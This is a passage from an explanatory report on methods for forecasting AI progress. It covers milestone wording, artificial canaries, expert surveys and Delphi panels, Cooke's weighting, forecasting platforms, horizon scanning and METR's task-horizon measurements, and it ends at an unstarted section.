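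Five levels are also too few to show a year's progress. Hobbs and colleagues used the indicators to describe their scenarios for 2030. In the scenario where progress stalls after 2025, they gave AI the same nine scores it had in late 2024, although they also reported gold-medal results in international mathematics and programming contests in 2025. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, and its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping the indicators current as a priority for that year.

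The remaining option is to describe a state of the world. In its scenarios, CFG counts AI research as automated when AI agents can speed up the entire process of AI research and development at least threefold, even if nobody has deployed them to do so. This milestone is closer to what a policymaker cares about than a test score is, but it is also hard to reach. Suppose writing code takes half of a research team's time, and an agent makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, a speed-up of only about 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double the pace. For a threefold speed-up, agents have to help with activities that take more than two-thirds of the team's time.

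The definition doesn't specify a baseline. A threefold speed-up over researchers with no AI tools is much easier to achieve than one over researchers with the tools of 2025. It also doesn't specify who decides whether the milestone has been met, and an unused capability would be hard for anyone to observe. Asking the researchers how much faster they work is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues cite two sets of randomised trials in which AI assistants helped programmers work roughly 26 to 30 per cent faster, but in another trial experienced developers became about 20 per cent slower while believing they had become faster.

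CFG's wording is adequate for a scenario because the writer can decide whether the speed-up has happened. A forecaster would need to add a trial, for example by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams with and without the agents and comparing how long the projects take.

### Artificial canaries

A well-worded milestone may still be of little use if it is reached at the same time as the change a government wanted to prepare for. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to find earlier milestones. An artificial canary is a milestone that warns of further progress in AI, as canaries once warned coal miners of dangerous air.

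The organisers first choose an event they want warning of, then ask experts what stands in its way. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine-learning researchers about the limitations of the methods they use every day, rather than about the steps to human-level AI, which are outside their expertise. They also advise asking psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone, reached when someone overcomes it.

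The experts then draw a causal graph, much like Gruetzemacher's map, with an arrow from each milestone to any that it helps make possible. Finally, they look for canaries, which are milestones that either have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks, meaning that something important can't be reached without them.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method using interviews with 25 experts about the limits of machine learning. The event was again "high-level machine intelligence", but they defined it as a system that performs at the level of an average adult on the cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require, which is much less demanding than the survey's definition. They drew the graph themselves and describe it as far from definitive.

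One part of the graph concerns "flexible memory", the ability to store information in a form that a system can retrieve and update as it learns more. Cremer and Whittlestone explain each arrow in this part. With two closely related milestones merged into one, it has six milestones and five arrows:

- Compact representations → flexible memory. A system has to compress what it perceives before it can store it efficiently.
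- Flexible memory → reinterpretation. To revise an old conclusion, a system has to retrieve and alter what it stored.
- Flexible memory → continual learning from changing data. New data has to modify old knowledge.
- Flexible memory → planning with delayed rewards. A system has to remember which earlier action led to the reward.
- Flexible memory → analogical reasoning. To compare a new case with an old one, a system has to recall the old one.

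Flexible memory is the obvious canary because it has four outgoing arrows, while the other milestones have one or none. But compact representations are a bottleneck, because all five other milestones depend on them. They would give an earlier but less specific warning, since flexible memory might still take years. A team with enough time could watch both, and check on memory more often if representations progress.

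Experts may disagree about the arrows, and a different graph can produce different canaries. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that experts discuss the graph with a mediator and take a majority vote if they cannot agree. Links that a diverse group accepts are more likely to be sound, and the organisers can mark the uncertain ones. They also argue that, realistically, the alternative to an imperfect graph is either no preparation or reliance on individual scholars' guesses, which they expect to be wrong more often. This is plausible, but they had not tested it, and they say only trials can show how accurate the method is. A majority vote also discards information. If a third of the experts draw a different graph, it would be safer to keep both versions and watch the canaries from each.

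Progress may also bypass a canary, and there are signs of this with memory. Hobbs and colleagues write that current systems rely largely on taking in more text at once and on making notes to look up later, and that developers might improve these techniques until they come close to continual learning. An observer waiting for the kind of flexible memory the experts described could then miss the arrival of an ability that was supposed to come after it.

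Cremer and Whittlestone do not answer this objection directly. Their definition of a bottleneck excludes milestones with an alternative route, but people often discover the alternative only after drawing the graph. They say that the graph will need revision as research advances, and that new links can turn other milestones into canaries. They prefer a low threshold for calling something a canary, because they think it is better to devote slightly too many resources to monitoring false alarms than to miss an important change. Watching more milestones makes it easier to notice a bypass, but it cannot help with a route that nobody has thought of.

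They have two more concerns, which apply even when the method works. Reaching a canary might lead to the later milestones so quickly that there is no time to act, so they suggest that future graphs include estimates of the delays. The graph might also show AI developers which problems to solve next and so speed up the progress it was meant to warn about. They think the benefits of public debate probably outweigh this risk, but advise caution.

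Careful wording can reduce the problem of bypassing. "Flexible memory" is too vague to check, so a team might instead test whether an agent corrected once by a user on each of 200 facts uses the corrected versions in at least 95 per cent of relevant tasks a week later, without reminders or retraining. An agent that passed by keeping good notes would count, because the test measures what the agent can do, not how. However, the arrow from flexible memory to analogical reasoning was based on a particular kind of memory, and an agent with good notes might be no better at analogies. The team would have to check the arrows again before treating a pass as a warning about all the later milestones.

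## Evidence from expert judgement

Once a team has worded a milestone, it needs evidence of when an AI system might reach it. For many milestones, nobody has measured anything that would support a trend line, so the evidence has to come from experts. Their answers depend partly on how the organisers ask. People tend to stay close to the first number they see (anchoring). In a group, senior or confident members pull others towards their own view. Some people also stop answering, which distorts the result if they differ from those who stay. Organisers mostly use one of five methods, and these problems affect each differently.

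### The one-off survey

In a one-off survey, each person fills in a questionnaire alone and the organisers combine the answers. Respondents can't dominate one another because they don't hear each other's views, and the method can reach thousands of people. But nobody can correct a respondent who misreads a question, and the question itself can anchor the answers.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known series of these surveys on AI. For the 2023 round, it invited about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had recently published in six leading venues. According to its *FAQ*, it paid respondents $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would have less reason to take part or stay away. In all, 2,778 researchers took part, about 15 per cent of those invited. Of those who answered one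 question, 95 per cent reached the final page.

The larger worry is that 85 per cent of those invited never started the survey. The organisers looked up details of many of them and found that women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to respond, and people with a first degree from Asia 84 per cent as likely. Researchers with Asian first degrees expect human-level AI sooner, so a balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. This check covers only traits that anyone can look up, so it can't show whether people ignored the invitation because they think such forecasts are worthless.

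The survey also included an experiment on question wording. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a milestone. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, Grace and colleagues found that the 50 per cent date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The second format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. One possible reason is that people shown 10, 20 and 50 years take them as the range the organisers consider sensible.

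This complicates the labour ministry's exercise, which asks only for probabilities at fixed dates. Splitting the panel of 24 would leave twelve people in each half, too few to measure the difference well. The team could instead ask everyone both questions, in random order, and have them explain any contradiction.

The organisers then have to combine the answers, and different rules give different results. If one expert says 10 per cent and another says 50, the ordinary average is 30 per cent. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9, and a 50 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying 1/9 by 1 and taking the square root gives odds of 1 to 3, which is a 25 per cent chance. The gap between the two methods widens when one expert is nearly certain. For forecasts of 1 and 50 per cent, the ordinary average is 25.5 per cent, while the geometric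 mean of odds gives about 9 per cent.

The geometric rule makes sense if an expert who says 1 per cent probably knows something the other doesn't, but the ordinary average is safer if that expert may just be overconfident. A safety team has another reason to prefer the average, because under the geometric rule one confident sceptic could lower the combined estimate so far that nobody acts on a serious warning.

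AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three answers, to show how that person's probability rises over time, and then averaged the curves. The headline date of 2047 is the year in which the respondents' average probability reaches 50 per cent, which does not mean that half of them expect the machines by then. The date would have been the same if half the researchers had said 95 per cent by 2047 and the other half 5 per cent. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100 per cent, so the method cannot represent someone who thinks the milestone may never be reached. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

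AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The new forecast date for machines that can do every task is 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The date for all occupations is 2098, so the gap between the two questions has narrowed to 56 years. The organisers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but also lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

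The organisers think the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues used to find participants. Researchers at those companies are the most likely to have seen unreleased systems. The answers were also 21 months old on publication, and the 2042 estimate reflects what AI researchers thought before any of the models released in 2025 or 2026 existed, rather than their current view.

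### Delphi

The first round of a Delphi exercise works like a survey. After each round, a facilitator sends all participants the group's answers and reasons without names, and participants can revise their own answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the organisers run out of time.

Anonymity limits the influence of dominant voices, since nobody can tell whether an argument came from a famous professor or a doctoral student. The first round also prevents people from anchoring on one another's answers. But in the second round the group's median becomes an anchor, and people may move towards it just to avoid standing out. Organisers can reduce this by showing the full spread of answers and asking anyone who changes their answer to name the argument that persuaded them.

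Dropout is the Delphi method's main weakness, because every round takes more of busy people's time. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 experts to a two-round Delphi. Fifteen took part and twelve finished. If the ministry's panel shrank at the same rate between rounds, it would fall from 24 people to 19.

Dropout can also look like agreement. In a panel of ten, two people might answer 10 per cent, six 40 per cent and two 80 per cent. If the four at the extremes then leave, the second round will show complete agreement at 40 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. A Delphi report should therefore compare the two rounds using only the people who answered both, and show separately the first-round answers of those who left.

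The OECD has also used Delphi to rate what AI can do. Before it developed the capability scales described earlier, it asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in tests written for people, such as its Survey of Adult Skills. Baret, Révai and colleagues report that experts in the 2016 pilot met for two days to discuss the survey's questions. This helped them agree on what the task meant, but it was expensive and left little time for individual thought. For later studies the OECD used a modified Delphi: an online survey, a three-hour online meeting about the results, and then a chance for the experts to change their ratings.

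Many experts said in the meeting how they would change their ratings, but none went back to do so. The OECD eventually stopped offering the option to revise ratings and supplemented the numerical averages with what people had said in the meeting. This kept the new information but lost some of Delphi's protection against the influence of vocal participants, because a summary of a discussion favours people who speak. A private vote on the disputed questions in the last half-hour of the meeting might have avoided this problem.

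The meeting was useful because often only one or two experts know of the system that can perform a particular task, and the rest need to hear about it and see the reference. Strict anonymity would prevent them from questioning the person who knows. Delphi's rules are better suited to questions where people weigh the same evidence differently than to questions where the evidence is scattered among the participants, as it often is with AI.

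In 2025, Alon and others reviewed 13 Delphi studies on AI, and researchers have run larger ones since. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 categories of AI risk. The study had three anonymous rounds in late 2025 (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 2026). The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 on the current course. The researchers define a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm (GlobeNewswire, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026). An expert could therefore give a high probability based on financial losses alone, without expecting mass deaths.

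Three rounds did not produce consensus on priorities. When the organisers asked for the three most worrying risks, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent. IDM reports that four others got between 21 and 24 per cent. A government deciding where to spend money would want to know that experts disagree this much after reading one another's reasons, though the method's founders at RAND might have seen the lack of consensus as a failure. Neither this study nor the one by Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI would gain particular abilities, so their results can't be compared with the AI Impacts dates.

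### IDEA and Cooke's classical model

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts discuss a question but keeps their estimates private. They first investigate the question and answer it alone. They then meet with a facilitator, mainly to make sure that everyone understands the question in the same way and has heard the relevant evidence. Afterwards they answer again, alone, and the organisers combine the second set of answers without requiring the experts to agree.

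A persuasive speaker can still influence the second estimates, so the results depend heavily on the facilitator. To limit anchoring, organisers often ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, because people who give a best guess first tend to put too narrow a range around it. Experts who miss the meeting or the second estimate leave gaps in the data, as they do in a Delphi, and the OECD's experience suggests that organisers should collect the second estimates before people go home.

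In the version of IDEA that Baret and colleagues describe, the organisers give some experts more weight than others. This weighting method comes from the classical model that the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Experts answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts don't. Their scores on these questions determine how much their answers to the real questions count.

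In the usual form of Cooke's model, an expert estimates the values that each quantity has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the low estimate, nine between the low and middle estimates, nine between the middle and high, and one above the high. The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's ranges were sound. An expert with three true values below the range, three above and seven in each of the middle bands scores about 0.10. With five in each of the four bands, the score falls to roughly 0.0001, so overconfident experts quickly lose almost all their influence.

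The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by always saying that a value lies between zero and a billion. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Suppose one expert has a calibration of 0.4 and an informativeness of 1.2, for a product of 0.48. Another gives much narrower ranges but is often wrong, and has scores of 0.05 and 2.0, for a product of 0.10. Dividing each product by the total of 0.58 gives weights of about 83 and 17 per cent.

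Suppose Cooke's model gives the better-calibrated of two experts five-sixths of the weight. If that expert puts the chance of a milestone by 2030 at 10 per cent and the other puts it at 50, the weighted forecast is about 17 per cent, compared with an equal-weight average of 30. The experts usually don't meet, so neither can dominate a discussion, but the forecast still depends mostly on one person. If that person drops out, it jumps from 17 to 50 per cent. A small panel that uses Cooke's model should therefore report the equal-weight result too.

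The difficulty for AI is finding seed questions that test the right skill. Organisers could ask for the task horizon that METR will report next spring, or the price of a given model in six months. Answering these well is some evidence of good judgement, but it may be only weak evidence that someone can foresee the effects of AI in 2040. Baret and colleagues also warn that valid weights are hard to obtain and that weighting can alienate experts. An expert who learns that her answers have a weight of 2 per cent, for example, may decline to take part again.

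### Forecasting platforms

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people post forecasts on public questions and revise them whenever they like. The site combines the forecasts and gives recent ones more weight, so those that people stop updating gradually matter less. Once the outcome is known, it scores everyone, regardless of job title. One weakness is anchoring, because newcomers who can see the crowd's forecast may copy it with a small adjustment. A platform can hide that forecast for the first few days, but later arrivals will still see it. Participants also choose themselves, and people who enjoy forecasting may differ from AI researchers in ways that nobody has measured.

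Platforms can also supply forecasters for foresight exercises. In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from AI, held a two-day workshop with about 20 professional forecasters and specialists. The participants started from four scenarios for 2030, listed developments that would make each one more likely, and forecast how various policies would change the odds. For example, their median forecast of the chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51 or 68 per cent, depending on policies for AI hardware.

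*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends conditional forecasts like this for governments, since a minister cannot tell from a probability alone whether a policy would change it. But each question in the workshop had only five or six forecasts on average. With five answers, the median is the third-highest, and one person changing their mind can shift it. Metaculus itself said that the figures had "low to moderate resilience".

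### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

When a survey is repeated with different people, its results can change because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts, therefore set up a panel in June 2025 to question the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers recruited people whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists from non-profit organisations. The panel had 339 experts when the paper came out in November. Selecting experts this way makes the results relevant to governments, but it lacks the simplicity of AI Impacts' rule, which was to invite every author the organisers could reach.

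Members of the public and superforecasters answer the same questions as the experts, for comparison. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of a US government tournament on forecasting world events. If experts and superforecasters disagree, the reason may be a difference in knowledge of AI or in forecasting habits. In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, though superforecasters expected slightly less progress.

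The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of those surveys and explained their answers in writing. The organisers gave them background figures, which can anchor forecasts. For a question on what share of American work hours would involve generative AI in 2030, respondents saw a current figure of 2 per cent. The source later revised its estimate, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1 per cent as the starting point. The median forecast of 18 per cent was nine times the figure respondents saw but only about four times the revised one, and we don't know what they would have forecast if they had seen the revised figure.

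The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Experts' forecast of AGI by 2050 came with several conditions. The result people are most likely to repeat is simply that experts expect AGI by 2050, which is close to the wording of a heading in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

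The organisers first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80 per cent. They then asked when this would happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The median answer was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

Allowing for the possibility that AGI never happens makes a large difference. If a typical expert sees an 80 per cent chance that AGI is ever developed and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that it arrives by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. For the overall chance to reach 50 per cent, the conditional chance must reach 62.5 per cent, midway between the answers of 50 per cent for 2050 and 75 per cent for 2065. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not around 2057 or 2058. This date is approximate, since the two medians may come from different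 experts.

The definition is also demanding. The AI system has to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it would replace. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. A company's private system would not count, nor would one that could do everything except, for example, the work of air traffic controllers. A footnote on the Institute's page gives a different definition, in which the system outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. Systems meeting the two definitions could arrive years apart, so readers using the forecast should check which wording the panellists saw.

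The event is also an agreement among panellists that a system meets the definition, which might come some time after it does. A vote can settle the question without a test covering every occupation, but it means the experts were partly forecasting one another's opinions.

The panel also asked a nearer-term question about when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected this by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. METR already publishes this measure, so people will be able to check the forecasts fairly soon.

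The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show who has changed their mind. In the first wave, the organisers asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered again in the eighth wave, nine months later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Although AI progressed rapidly in that time, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74 per cent of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

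Studies differ on how much the choice of experts matters. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical than those at leading AI companies that AI would speed up its own development explosively.

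Both findings can be right. The panel's questions were mostly about AI's uses and effects across society, where company researchers have no special information, whereas the interviews were about AI research itself. Twenty-five people are too few to measure how large the divide is, but a team asking about the automation of AI research would be wise to include both groups and report their answers separately.

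### Why the dates differ

The dates from the surveys, the panel and Metaculus differ by up to 22 years. The Metaculus figures come from its list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026, when each question had more than 1,700 forecasters.

| Who answered, and when | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
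| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 2042 |
| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if this happens before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if this happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

Averaging these figures would be misleading, and their range does not measure expert disagreement, because most rows differ in the event, the people and the form of the question. Only the panel's two groups answered the same question at the same time, and their answers were three years apart. The newest expert figure is later than the older ones, but the panel answered a different question and had different members, so this does not show that experts became more cautious between 2024 and 2026.

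The direction of change within each series is more informative. The AI Impacts date came forward by one year between 2016 and 2022, by thirteen in the next year or so, and by five in the fourteen months after that. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, forecasts on Metaculus's two AGI questions have gone from about fifty years away to about five, even where the criteria include robotics. The Metaculus forecasts confirm the survey trend less strongly than they appear to, because researchers and Metaculus users saw the same new models and read the same commentary. If both groups overreacted to ChatGPT, their forecasts would still have moved together.

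### AI models as panel members

An AI model can answer every question in every round for a few dollars, so it is an attractive substitute for experts who drop out if it forecasts well enough. Halawi, Zhang, Chen and Steinhardt built a system that searches the news, generates several forecasts and combines them. They report in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) that it came close to the combined forecast of people on forecasting platforms and beat it in some settings.

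Testing an AI forecasting system on past events can give misleading results, because its training data may include the outcomes. Karger and colleagues avoided this in *ForecastBench* (2025) by asking only about events that had not yet happened. In their first results, expert forecasters beat the best model. Later in 2025, Alur and colleagues reported in *AIA Forecaster* that their system had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. On a harder set of questions, it did worse than the consensus of prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with that consensus gave better results than the consensus alone.

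This last result is probably the best argument for including AI models, because a panel member can be useful without being the best forecaster in the group. Newer models may well do better than the ones in these studies. But the evidence is mostly about events that resolve within months, so it is of little use for judging whether a model can predict what AI will do in 2035.

A further problem with a panel made up entirely of AI models is that their errors are likely to be similar, which makes averaging less useful. For ten unbiased forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging cuts the expected squared error by 72 per cent. With a correlation of 0.8, it cuts it by only 18 per cent, which is less than two people with unrelated errors would achieve. Ten copies of one model, each told to act as a different expert, are probably closer to the second case. The range of their answers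 mostly reflects those instructions, though it may be mistaken for a range of expert opinion.

A model's training text includes the published surveys on the future of AI, so a model that answers "around 2047" may be repeating Grace and colleagues. A team that counted this as a new opinion would then be counting the survey twice. The companies that train the models also have a commercial interest in what people believe about AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and the same argument seems to apply to a model on the panel.

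That RAND report is an example of how much of this work models already do. Three language models wrote most of the first draft, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The finished text still contains a misreading of the survey question about all occupations, as described earlier. Human authors make such mistakes too, and outsiders cannot tell whether a person or a model made this one, but the error shows that human checking does not catch everything.

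For now it seems best to use AI models alongside a human panel and to report the two sets of forecasts separately. Between Delphi rounds, a model could write the strongest case against the group's median, which might raise an argument that nobody had made. If the organisers also score the model's short-term forecasts, they will eventually have some evidence of how much weight to give it.

### Using the spread and the reasons

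Expert forecasts are good evidence of what informed people believe and how much they disagree. In the panel's first three waves, about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (a set of famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 per cent, another quarter put it below 30 per cent, and the median was 60 per cent. A planner who sees only the median might treat the outcome as roughly a coin toss and miss this disagreement. Finding out what the two groups know or assume that makes them differ would be more useful.

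A team can follow up on disagreements between groups of experts if its survey collects written reasons as well as dates. For example, one group may expect progress because AI systems can check mathematical proofs automatically, while the other doubts that this will lead to new ideas. The team can then look for a milestone that would distinguish the two views, and ask in a later round whether the result changed anyone's mind.

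A larger sample does not make the forecast itself more certain. The uncertainty band around the AI Impacts curve was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that this was because more people had answered, and that their predictions had not converged. A survey of 20,000 people would measure their average opinion almost exactly, but that average could still be wrong by decades about when the technology will arrive.

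A panel can't supply information that its members don't have, such as the results of unreleased models. Expertise in building AI doesn't guarantee skill in forecasting it, and a well-explained forecast can still be wrong. Judging whether experts or superforecasters have been more accurate requires checking their past forecasts, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be fully scored yet. AI Impacts advises readers to treat its figures as rough estimates, and says that urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

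## Evidence from scanning and measured trends

Experts can only weigh evidence they have noticed, and a panel that meets twice a year will miss a lot of what happens in AI. A foresight team also needs to search for new developments and measure how fast known ones are progressing.

### Horizon scanning as a procedure

In horizon scanning, a team chooses its sources, collects signals of change, filters them by novelty and consequence, groups the related ones, and repeats the search on a schedule. Hobbs and colleagues used this method, along with others, for the OECD's study of AI up to 2030.

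The scan drew on research literature and interviews with experts from different backgrounds, and covered information available up to October 2025. It found failures as well as successes, whereas a scan of company announcements alone would mostly find successes. Leading AI systems beat human experts on PhD-level science questions, on which AI had scored only slightly above chance in 2023. On precisely specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, expert graders rated the AI's work as equal to or better than a person's 47.6 per cent of the time. AI also matched human translators on a benchmark of widely spoken languages. But its reasoning was much worse in languages with little training text, and it still made things up.

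The labour ministry in the earlier example could filter these signals by scoring each from 1 to 5 for novelty (how far it departs from what the team had assumed) and for consequence (how much it would change the decision if true). The result on 44 occupations might get 4 for novelty and 5 for consequence. The translation result might get 3 and 1, because it has little to do with how many programmers to train. The team should record the strength of the evidence separately, because the first sign of a change often comes from a single source, and requiring strong evidence would filter out the signals the scan is meant to find. Someone should check any signal that scores high on both scales but has weak support.

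Grouping signals can raise questions that no single signal would. For example, invented facts and poor reasoning in less common languages might both be signs that AI systems rely heavily on memorised patterns. Some experts argue that AI systems do this, while others disagree. Hobbs and colleagues note that current methods could reach a ceiling if the first group is right.

The schedule matters because a scan goes out of date quickly. The OECD published its study in February 2026, four months after its cut-off date, and by some measures the length of the tasks AI completes can double in that time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. It recommends tracking several indicators in real time and agreeing on events that would trigger a reassessment, such as AI systems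 completing multiweek software projects on their own. A small team could probably manage a monthly search, with an extra meeting whenever a trigger occurs.

### AI tools for scanning

Scanning involves a lot of reading, so AI is an obvious tool for it. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a joint paper with the OECD, reports a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two-thirds already used AI in their foresight work. Of these, 60 per cent used it for horizon scanning and 69 per cent for analysing or grouping trends.

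Users mentioned saving time more than any other benefit. The paper estimates that simple uses, such as a first scan or a summary, speed up the work by about 10 to 15 per cent. This figure comes from practitioners' own reports, which can be wrong. Some software developers, for example, believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Their main worry was unreliable or shallow output. They also said that AI tools often don't show their sources, so people have to spend time checking them, and that the tools rely too much on English-language, Western and historical material. Their most serious complaint for scanning was that AI has difficulty identifying unknown or improbable signals, which are much of what scanning is meant to find. AI therefore seems safer for collecting and grouping signals than for deciding which to discard.

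A team that lets AI filter signals can check a random sample of the items it discards. If the tool discards 2,000 items and a person finds three worth keeping in a sample of 200, the tool has probably missed about 30 in all. The World Economic Forum suggests using different tools in parallel to validate results. This should catch some invented facts, but tools trained on similar text may well miss the same signals.

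Confidentiality rules can also prevent government teams from giving internal documents to an AI tool. Only 53 per cent of public-sector respondents thought they had the relevant skills, compared with 93 per cent in the private sector. Among the organisations already using AI for foresight, only 27 per cent had formal ethical guidelines, according to their staff.

### How METR measures a task horizon

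A scan can show that AI agents are completing longer projects, but only repeated measurement can show how quickly project length is growing. The best-known measure is METR's task horizon.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and checks for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve relating the agent's probability of success to task length, and finds the length at which that probability is 50 per cent.

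Suppose the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks has odds of 1 to 1. At eight hours its odds are 2 to 1, and at four hours they are 4 to 1, which is an 80 per cent chance. Its task horizon is therefore 16 hours at 50 per cent success and four hours at 80 per cent.

A 16-hour task horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so its chance of completing any particular task may be much higher or lower. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The ministry's choice of which software projects count could therefore decide whether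 a model passes.

The times are also for people who are new to the project. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, who would need longer than someone who already knows the code.

### Current values and competing doubling times

In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated task horizons of 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes (confidence interval 170 to 729) for Claude Opus 4.5. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' task horizons by up to 20 per cent.

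By May, METR's tasks were too easy to measure Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon precisely. METR put it at 16 hours or more and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. This is a lower bound for one model, so we can't infer from it how far the best models could go. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Its January suite had only 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on just five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

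The new task suite METR released on 20 November 2026 adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) attributes both figures to the news site The Information.

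The doubling time depends on the task suite and on which models METR includes. The last column below shows how long the task horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 167 hours, or one working month.

| Models and task suite | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original suite | 196 days | 22 months |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 18 months |
| Since 2023, January 2026 suite | 131 days | 15 months |
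| Since 2024, original suite | 109 days | 12 months |
| Since 2024, January 2026 suite | 89 days | 10 months |
| November 2026 suite | About 3.6 months | 12 months |

People often quote the 196-day figure as seven months, as METR does, although it is closer to six and a half. Many also quote four months, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives as the pace to which progress may have accelerated in 2024.

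In both older suites, a later starting year gives a shorter doubling time, which suggests that progress accelerated, since under steady growth the starting year would make no difference. The size of the acceleration is less certain, because the change in doubling time from 109 to 89 days came mostly from METR's choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the values for older models and raised them for recent ones.

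### When could an agent complete a one-month project?

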